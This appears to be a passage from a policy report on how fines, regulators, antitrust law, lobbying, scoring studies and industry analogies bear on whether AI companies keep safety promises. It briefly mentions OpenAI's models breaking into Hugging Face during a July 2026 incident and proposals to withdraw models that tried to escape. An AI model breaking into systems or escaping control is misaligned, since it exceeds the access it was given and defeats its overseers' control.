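In the earlier example, a company would gain $500 million by releasing a model early. Even if the company were certain to get caught, California would have to prove more than 500 violations before its fines outweighed that gain. California's legislature considered a maximum fine of $10 million before cutting it to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Even the original fines would have been small compared with the revenue of the leading developers.

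The European fine can reach 3% of a company's revenue from the previous year, so it grows with the company. If Anthropic's revenue were $17 billion a quarter for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, the same penalty as in the earlier example, where a 25% chance of getting caught was enough to make the promise believable. But if a company's revenue has tripled since the previous year, the maximum is only about 1% of its current revenue.

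*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU can shut a company out of its market as well as fine it. A developer that earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe would lose about 10% of a year's revenue in a six-month ban, more than three times the maximum fine. Regulators may hesitate to use such a severe penalty, because European hospitals and businesses would lose the model too.

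The American laws probably do more to raise q, the chance of getting caught. Large developers must regularly send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about. SB 53 also protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. An engineer with a copy of a suppressed test result could expose a breach that inspectors would not find. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might then cost it far more in lost customers than the fine.

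### Misleading customers and investors

Older laws also punish companies for false statements. In 2011, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users. Facebook accepted a settlement that included no fine but required it to improve its conduct. In 2019, the commission fined the company $5 billion for violating that settlement. Breaking a promise to consumers can therefore be expensive, although Facebook was fined only after eight years and a second breach.

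Investors can sue too. In the United States they generally have to show that a company made a false statement that mattered to them, that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. Suppose a developer falsely tells shareholders that it tested a model for biological risks. If the truth comes out and the share price falls by 20%, the shareholders have a plausible case. For a company worth $1 trillion, that fall would be $200 billion.

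A promise about the future is harder to enforce in this way. If the developer sincerely says it will pause when a model becomes too dangerous, then changes its mind two years later, its original statement wasn't false. American law also gives companies some protection for forecasts and plans if they add suitable warnings. Outsiders can therefore rely more on a statement that a company has done something than on a statement that it will.

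Shareholders also don't always want the company to keep its safety promises, because they gain if it profits from breaking one and nobody finds out. They sue after the share price falls, and the harm may already have happened by then.

### Whether regulators can deliver

Regulators need the same five parts of governance capacity as companies. The AI Office has plenty of formal authority. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers.

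Staffing looks like the weakest part of EU AI Act enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). McNeil reported a few days later that the EU AI Office was adding 38 people. But a late-September *New York Times* article, cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), still put the AI safety unit at only about 40. By comparison, Anthropic alone moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work in 2026. The research group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (quoted in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

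Forty people can still do useful work. A few lawyers can compare a company's safety framework with its records. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a panel of 60 independent experts whom the office can consult. Finding a subtle fault in a new model is much harder, because it takes engineers who could earn several times as much at the company they are inspecting.

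The July break-in also exposed limits to the office's authority and information. According to Uuk's newsletter, the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the incident. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. A regulator that learns of an accident after it becomes public can punish the company but can't prevent the accident.

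By 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, by its own account, and it had tested many leading models before their release. But the government set it up without the power to demand a model or block a launch, so it depends on agreements with developers. If a developer delivers a model late, or gives the testers three days with it instead of three weeks, the institute can complain but can't impose a fine.

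The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements, and on a smaller budget. Congress gave its predecessor $10 million in 2024, about what Anthropic now earns in 80 minutes. Nguyen writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the White House runs a voluntary process for evaluating advanced models' hacking abilities but won't disclose much about it. Without more detail, outsiders can't judge how much a pass shows, even if the tests are excellent.

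### Whether a new government can undo a rule

A president can quickly reverse a predecessor's order. In October 2023, Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A few months later, his administration removed the word "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name.

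Laws passed by a legislature last longer, but Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 explicitly yields to federal law that does so. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act days later, the National Law Review notes. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the administration can challenge one in court or press Congress to replace it.

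A company planning years ahead has less reason to obey a law it doubts will survive. If a developer would face a $2 billion penalty for breaking a promise, but thinks there is a 50% chance that politicians will remove the penalty before the promise matters, the expected penalty is only $1 billion.

European rules are harder to reverse, because the EU's member governments and its Parliament have to agree on changes. They did agree to a delay in the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026 that postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment left intact the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, the part of the Act that most affects frontier developers. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that it also expanded the office's supervision in other ways. However, Trump's anger at European fines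 on American companies may make the Commission cautious about using its powers over general-purpose models.

### When each company waits for the other

A law can also solve a collective action problem that no company can solve alone. Anthropic gave this problem as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each either hold back a powerful model for more testing or race to release it. The invented figures below show how much each company values each outcome, in billions of dollars, counting its profits and its wish to avoid a catastrophe.

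| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B holds back, A prefers to hold back too, because 6 is more than 5. If B races, A prefers to race, because 4 is more than 1. B faces the same choice. Both companies do best when both hold back (the top left corner), but if each expects the other to race, both will race and get 4.

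A's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will hold back, holding back is worth 3.5 to A on average and racing is worth 4.5. At 75%, both choices are worth 4.75. A will hold back only if it is more than 75% confident that B will too, even though both companies sincerely want restraint.

Outside inspection can give each company confidence that the other is keeping a joint commitment. Nguyen reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators the same access as employees and letting them publish their findings with only limited redactions. If evaluators can see whether OpenAI has stopped a training run, Anthropic doesn't have to take OpenAI's word for it, and neither company has to show its research to the other.

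Trust isn't enough if racing alone is very profitable. If the 5s in the table were 8s, so that a company gained more by racing while its rival waited, each company would do better by racing whatever the other did. A legal penalty can fix this. If a company that races while the other holds back can expect to lose 3, its 8 falls back to 5, and the first table applies again. The penalty only has to be large enough to remove the advantage of cheating.

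More competitors make agreement harder. If A has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that they all do is about 59%, well short of 75%. Nguyen also warns that businesses keep adopting open-weight models, mostly from China, which anyone can download and run. American companies could all keep their agreement and still lose customers to models that no agreement covers. A short delay is easier to sustain than a long one because rivals have less time to catch up.

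### The antitrust obstacle

When competitors agree to slow down, customers may sue them. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a lawsuit in California, six days after the leaders of four AI companies publicly agreed on the need to slow down. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would leave paying customers with worse products, and they want to represent paid subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

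The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation. If bakers agreed to bake less bread, the price of bread would probably rise, and the law treats such agreements with great suspicion even when the bakers give a good reason.

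The companies can reply that they never made an agreement. Amodei published an essay, the others said they agreed with it, and nobody set a date or a length for the slowdown. That defence is fairly strong, but it weakens as the commitment becomes firmer. If the companies signed a detailed agreement with inspections and penalties, which the payoff table suggests they need, their opponents would have much better evidence.

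Safety might not be a good defence either. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court answered that Congress had chosen competition, and an industry can't excuse itself by arguing that competition is harmful. Judges may treat a temporary delay in releasing a dangerous model differently, but a cautious company lawyer would not want to rely on that.

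Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay of 12 September, where he asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by granting a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver. Both can be right, because OpenAI can isolate its own training runs without anyone's permission, but it would risk violating antitrust law by negotiating with Google over how long both should delay their next models.

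Uncertainty also discourages much milder cooperation. Just Security reports that company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact peers at other companies, even about security problems. In December 2024, American regulators withdrew, without replacing, their guidelines on when competitors could work together. CEI, a free-market research group, complained about this when it asked for new guidance on AI safety.

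Congress could pass an exemption or a "safe harbor", a rule that protects companies that meet stated conditions. Lawfare suggests copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Regulators could also issue guidance promising to weigh the benefits of honest safety work before calling it illegal. In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked its panel of antitrust experts about both options. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. The panel includes former senior enforcers, and several members had already called for the return of safe harbors in guidance when they answered an earlier question for the Chamber's *The Prompt*.

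The experts have good reason to be wary of a broad exemption. Companies could use it to delay expensive improvements, share their business plans or keep smaller competitors out, and describe it all as safety. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, worries about "private self-serving agreements" between the most powerful technology companies, which is a reasonable concern whatever the merits of the lawsuit.

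But guidance from regulators doesn't prevent private lawsuits. The four subscribers could have sued even if the government had approved of the slowdown, and customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Guidance is probably enough for sharing information about a security flaw or designing a common test. For an agreement to delay models, the companies would need a narrow exemption, perhaps one that requires a government official to attend the discussions and bans any talk of prices. The government could also order the delay, in which case the companies would not need an agreement.

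### What lobbying reveals

A company that intends to keep its promises has less to lose from a law that punishes breaking them, so supporting such a law is some evidence of sincerity. The evidence is stronger if the law would apply to the company soon and carry a large penalty.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a suitable agreement with federal testers. This could have been a sensible way to avoid duplicate paperwork, or a way to avoid enforcement by the state attorney general. Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it went beyond the law, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

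Political donations support a similar conclusion. Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation doesn't prove OpenAI's position. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation, which was a real cost, though small for a company of its size.

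A company can also support regulation for selfish reasons. Anthropic has already paid for many of the safeguards that a strict law would require, so the law might burden its competitors more. Gavin Baker made this point about Amodei's proposals. An outsider can partly test for this motive by checking whether the company supports rules that would hurt it, such as a large fine for breaking its own framework or a power to block its next model.

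Private lobbying is more revealing than a public endorsement, because the company isn't trying to impress its customers. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

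Under the court requirement, the government could rarely have stopped a release, because proving that a catastrophe is imminent would be very difficult before anyone had used the model. But Anthropic could sincerely want regulation and, after its dispute with the Pentagon, still want a judge to check the regulator.

Letting unlicensed evaluators do the work is harder to explain innocently. Anthropic may have worried that licensing would leave too few evaluators, since the field is small. But it had publicly argued for strong outside checks, and the Gujarat auditors showed that such checks are worth little when nobody supervises the people doing them. The bill suggests that Anthropic wanted regulation on terms it found comfortable, though it doesn't prove that the company's public support for regulation was false. Outsiders should give its endorsements less weight than they would give to support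 for a law that could stop its next release.

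## How far institutions have kept their promises

Seven AI companies made the first major set of promises to a government in July 2023, when they signed the White House's voluntary commitments. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House did not set up a way to monitor them, so outsiders had to work out for themselves whether the companies had kept their word.

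### Sixteen companies, thirty questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on eight commitments. The companies promised to attack their own models to find faults (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and audio, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

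Wang and colleagues split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and journalism. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions. The whole team discussed any disagreement. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so many of these questions must have been hard to answer.

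One indicator was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse of its products. The White House never defined that term. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Google passed because safety assessments were part of its process for launching models. Inflection, a small chatbot company, passed because its safety team could block malicious users. The other 14 companies failed. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but Wang and colleagues found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. OpenAI probably had people doing this work and lost the point because it didn't describe them.

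The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13%).

Scores varied just as much between commitments. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, and 15 listed forbidden uses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a standing arrangement to share unpublished information with the government. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws averaged 34%, and protection of model weights averaged 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. (The detailed results put the figure for weights at 23%, but only by giving full marks to Palantir, on the grounds that it doesn't build frontier models.)

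### What the scores can't show

If researchers score institutions only on what they publish about managing AI risks, an institution that keeps its promises but publishes nothing will get a zero, and one that breaks its promises but claims to keep them will get full marks.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they had done. Secrecy matters most for model weights, because a detailed description of a company's defences would help a thief. The 17% could therefore greatly understate how secure the weights actually are.

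Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the 34% score on rewards, because a company that offers a reward has to publicize it to attract reports. Eight companies still scored zero, which is probably the most damaging result in the study.

Some scores are too generous. Companies that don't generate images or audio got all four points for labelling them. Without these points, Anthropic's score falls only from 80% to 77%, but Inflection's falls from 37% to 27%. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a helpful step even if they were doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

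More importantly, the scores don't show what the promises changed. All 16 companies describe their models' capabilities, for example, but they may do so because it helps sell the models. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. If so, a high score is little evidence that signing made a company safer.

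Read literally, the promises also covered very few models. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model anyway. That is a fair test of the spirit of the commitments, but a company with weak models could argue that they did not yet apply to it.

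Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that collect such promises:

- Each promise should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.
- Promises should fit the company, or its role in the industry. It makes little sense to ask a company that trains no models to guard its model weights.
- The public should be able to check the result, for instance through a report six months later that lists what each company did and what it changed because of the promise.

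Requiring companies to say what they changed would have helped most with this study, because they could not then have taken credit for existing practices. Anthropic already publishes a page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done. Such a page is useful, though the company is still assessing itself.

### The Seoul promises two years on

The Seoul promises of May 2024 were easier to check because companies had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories that month. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise and gave six of them an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

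METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the eight signatories, out of 20, that still had no framework for severe risks in December 2025. Six, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, had published nothing similar. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The most demanding part of the promise was to stop developing or deploying a model if the company couldn't keep its risks below the limit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of the other 12 companies' frameworks set conditions for stopping. Nine did so for deployment and eight for development, but only six did so for both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. So 30% of the signatories had a published policy that covered both parts of this commitment.

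A framework can also contain the right headings but commit the company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 weighted criteria that draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they think may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint is that the wording is often too vague to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

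### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes a broader assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The evidence, collected up to 3 June, came from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

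Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. Mistral, Elon Musk's xAI and China's DeepSeek all failed. Grades were lowest for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI, and no company got above a D+ in that category. Of the eight companies also in the previous edition, four got a lower grade than before, one got a higher grade and three got the same grade.

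The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had covered both development and deployment. The Index doesn't cover the other two, Microsoft and G42.

Readers have some reason to discount the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks, and that several of the experts share its worries. Two of the 37 indicators measure whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025.

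Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, even though customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral still lacked the full safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

### Why the measures disagree

Meta scored 67% for keeping its White House promises and got a D+ for safety. Both results could be right.

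| Measure | What it asks | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House score | Did 16 companies do what they promised in 2023? | Companies' own documents, to December 2024 | 13% to 83%, average 53% |
| Seoul grades | Did 16 companies fulfil every part of the promise? | What companies had made public by February 2025 | Six did |
| Seoul count | Had 20 companies published a framework? | Published documents, December 2025 | Twelve had |
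| AI Safety Index | How good are nine companies' safety practices? | Documents, news and a survey, to June 2026 | F to C+ |

The two scores differ mainly because the White House score measures a company against its own promises, while the Index measures it against what experts think safety requires. A company that promises little can therefore keep every promise and still score poorly on the Index.

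The two measures rank companies similarly, though only four companies appear in both. The White House score ranks them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the Index ranks them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI beat Anthropic by a single point out of 30 on the White House score, so the difference in order means little. The measures differ mainly in how high they set the standard.

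METR and the Index's experts disagree more sharply about xAI. METR includes it among the companies whose frameworks set conditions for halting a release. The experts found that no procedure linked xAI's danger thresholds to its release decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". METR was recording what the framework contained, while the experts were judging whether it would ever stop a release. The Index also ranks Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) above xAI, although Z.ai has broken its Seoul promise to publish a framework and xAI has kept it. The experts attribute Z.ai's grade largely to Chinese regulation.

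All these measures reward companies for being open. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places in the Index, and the four that didn't took the bottom four. Safer companies may be more willing to answer questions, or answering may itself earn better grades, and the Index's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

This problem may be growing. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on how much they disclose, found that 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. If someone repeated the White House scoring today, a company could lose points because it had stopped publishing, even if its behaviour hadn't changed.

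### Chemical companies that promised to be cleaner

To find out whether a promise changes behaviour, researchers need to compare companies that made it with similar companies that didn't. They have done this for the chemical industry, but not for AI.

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared that the public and Congress would turn against the whole industry. In 1989 their trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. Members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. The association could in theory expel a company that ignored the codes, but it wasn't known to have done so.

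The economists Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They had an advantage that researchers studying AI lack, because American law has required large plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not they belong to any programme. King and Lenox followed thousands of plants until 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size and type.

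Dirtier companies were more likely to join. Emissions fell over the period among both members and non-members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

Non-members may have become cleaner partly because the programme raised expectations across the industry, in which case the comparison understates its effect. The comparison also relies on emissions that the plants reported themselves. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, using different statistical methods and data up to 2001, later estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than they would have outside the programme.

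The same two economists found that membership cut accidents by roughly two thirds. This may be because an explosion is hard to hide and destroys the company's own property, while extra fumes from a chimney mostly harm the neighbours. If so, the programme worked where companies already had strong reasons to improve, and mainly helped them learn how. An AI company might similarly welcome shared advice on protecting its most valuable property from thieves, but neglect risks that fall on other people.

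### Nuclear plants that inspected one another

American nuclear companies set up a stricter system after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know from their own work where problems are easy to miss. They spend a couple of weeks watching operators, reading records and interviewing staff, then grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but lets the companies' chief executives know how their plants compare, so a chief executive with a poorly graded plant has to face the others. The industry's insurer has also used the grades in setting premiums.

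Joseph Rees's standard history of INPO is titled *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because every company knew that a second accident anywhere could close all their plants. Each therefore had a selfish reason to care how the others behaved.

Even so, peer pressure was not always enough. INPO spent years warning the company that ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little result. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and its top executives soon left. Before the shutdown, the chance of getting caught (q) was already high because INPO's inspectors knew about the problem, but the penalty (P) was too small to make the managers act.

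Safety at American nuclear plants improved a great deal after 1980. The average reactor shut down automatically about seven times that year, and fewer than twice a year by the early 1990s. But no one can tell how much of this was due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because every company joined, leaving no comparison group, and the government was tightening its own rules at the same time. INPO and the regulator also missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining.

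| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear peer inspection | AI companies' voluntary promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself | Teams that include staff from other companies | Mostly the company, with some outside testers |
| Penalty for failing | None in practice | Embarrassment, dearer insurance and possible closure by the regulator | Mostly bad publicity |
| Rivalry between members | Strong | Weak, since most companies had their own region | Very strong |
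| Evidence of an effect | Good, and mostly disappointing for pollution | Encouraging, but with no comparison group | Scores with no comparison group |

Elon Musk's proposal that AI companies test each other's models resembles the nuclear system. Having so few developers would help, since half a dozen chief executives can easily meet in one room. Each company's fortunes also depend partly on how the others behave. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the calls for a slowdown affected the whole industry.

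A nuclear company lost nothing by teaching its methods to a plant 500 miles away, because the two sold electricity to different customers. AI companies compete with each other, so an engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things worth billions to Google. A disaster at one AI company might also send its customers to a competitor. The inspectors at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant were backed by a regulator that could close it, and American AI developers don't yet face such a regulator.

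### Which promises companies keep

AI companies have most often kept promises to publish something, join something or use a common standard. These promises cost little, and some bring in business. All 16 companies that signed the White House commitments joined a government-run consortium on AI safety. The eight that make images or audio scored an average of 84% on labelling them, aided by a technical standard that six of them helped run.

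Companies are worse at keeping promises that are vague or that invite outsiders to look for faults. They have also abandoned promises that became much harder to keep after they made them, such as Anthropic's promise to pause and Google's pledge on weapons.

A deadline and an outside enforcer may help institutions keep their promises. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that OpenAI met the deadline in its agreement with California's attorney general for adding a second independent director. OpenAI reportedly broke its promise to give the Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, and nobody outside the company could enforce that promise. But adding a director also costs far less than providing that much computing power, so these two cases can't show whether enforcement or cost made the difference.

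The evidence for the whole pattern is fairly weak, since it comes from a small group of companies over about three years. Researchers can also see public acts much more easily than private ones, so promises to publish would look better kept even if companies treated all their promises alike. The poor record on rewards for reporting flaws suggests that visibility isn't the whole explanation, because those rewards are public too. The best-designed study, of chemical plants in the 1990s, gives good reason to doubt promises that nobody checks, but it can't show how much checking would be enough for AI.

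The White House accord of September 2026 offers a chance to collect better evidence. If each of the six signatories published a list of the controls and audits it had before it signed, researchers could see in a year what it had added, without crediting it for an auditor it already had in August. They could then compare the signatories with developers that didn't sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

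## Criteria for judging an institution's commitment

Researchers have published several sets of criteria for judging AI companies' promises. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the research organisation GovAI, was an early one. Graders using it consider whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can check. The rubric divides these questions into seven criteria, such as robustness and external scrutiny, and 21 more specific indicators. Graders score each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard").

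One of Alaga and colleagues' criteria is "credibility", by which they mean how likely a company's framework is to work if the company follows it. A company could therefore get an A for credibility without intending to follow the framework.

Graders could apply the rubric in three ways. Outside experts, ideally more than 20, could grade the framework in a survey. They could also do a Delphi study, in which they grade separately, read one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them and then revise their grades. Or auditors could grade the framework after reading confidential documents and interviewing staff, which would give them the most information but depends on the company's cooperation.

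Stelling and colleagues rated companies' frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI, scoring them on 65 criteria from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that most companies could promise much more.

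SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because it covers version 2.2 of the company's policy, which was in place before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The ratings assess only companies' written commitments. xAI's framework included a commitment to share test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results.

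Contributors to AI safety forums have proposed less formal standards that don't use scores. They want companies to separate plans from binding commitments and to tie precautions to particular warning signs. If a company promises to adopt a restraint only if its competitors do too, they want it to explain what assurance of its competitors' compliance it would accept. They have also suggested specific promises, such as withdrawing a model that has demonstrably tried to escape.

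### Whether raters agree

None of this work shows how closely independent raters would agree about a safety framework. Alaga and colleagues graded only imaginary frameworks, as an illustration, and expect real graders to be inconsistent. At SaferAI, one researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. This review probably removed mistakes, but it doesn't show how much two people's scores would have differed if they had worked separately. The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades behind its averages confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a mixture of As and Fs.

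Related work provides some evidence of how often assessors agree. Two researchers scoring the White House commitments of 2023 agreed on 76% of their yes-or-no decisions. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes a test in which two assessors rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating 60% of the time and came within one level of each other on 29 of the 30 controls. Two people choosing ratings at random would come within one level 62.5% of the time, so the second result is less impressive than it looks.

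The assessors disagreed mostly where documents described a control but contained no separate evidence that anyone used it. Safety frameworks consist largely of such descriptions, so raters may well agree even less about them. They would probably agree more about things they can inspect, such as a signed contract or dated meeting minutes.

### Seven questions

The published rubrics take a long time to apply and mostly grade whole documents. The questions below are for judging whether an institution is able and motivated to keep a single promise.

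| Question | Good evidence | Weak evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the promise precise enough to break? | It specifies an act, a date and a test that outsiders can apply | It specifies an act, but the institution judges when it applies | It expresses only values or hopes |
| Can someone inside enforce it? | A person or committee has already overruled the leadership on a similar matter | Someone has the power on paper | Only the people who would profit from a breach can decide |
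| What has it already cost? | A loss, after subtracting any benefits, that an insincere institution would have avoided | Spending that also helps the business | Nothing beyond writing it |
| Would outsiders notice a breach? | Independent people check the records regularly and publish their findings | The institution reports on itself, or staff could speak up | The records are secret and no outsider may see them |
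| What would a breach cost? | More than the gain, even allowing for the chance of escaping detection | Bad publicity, or a fine the institution could easily pay | Nothing that anyone can identify |
| Who can change the promise, and how fast? | Changes need an outsider's consent or months of notice | The board can change it quickly but has to explain why | The leadership can drop it overnight |
| What did the institution do the last time keeping its word was expensive? | It kept a similar promise at a similar cost | It kept a cheaper or very different promise | It has never faced the choice |

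If an institution abandoned a similar promise when keeping it required greater sacrifices, its record counts against the new promise, which is worse than having "no evidence".

Many promises are too vague to check. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. They also depended on developers in several countries stopping together, and no company offered to go first, so nobody could show that one of these companies had broken its word.

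Small changes in wording can matter too. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework from 2025 and found that "would" had become "may" in several places. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils responsible for it, but the next version mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly explained the changes. An outsider should therefore compare a promise with its previous version, which often takes only a few minutes.

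Companies tend to describe how they make decisions better than who could overrule those decisions. Ten of the 12 frameworks scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to proceed with a model, but the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. The Future of Life Institute's experts could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They also recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override its Safety Advisory Group.

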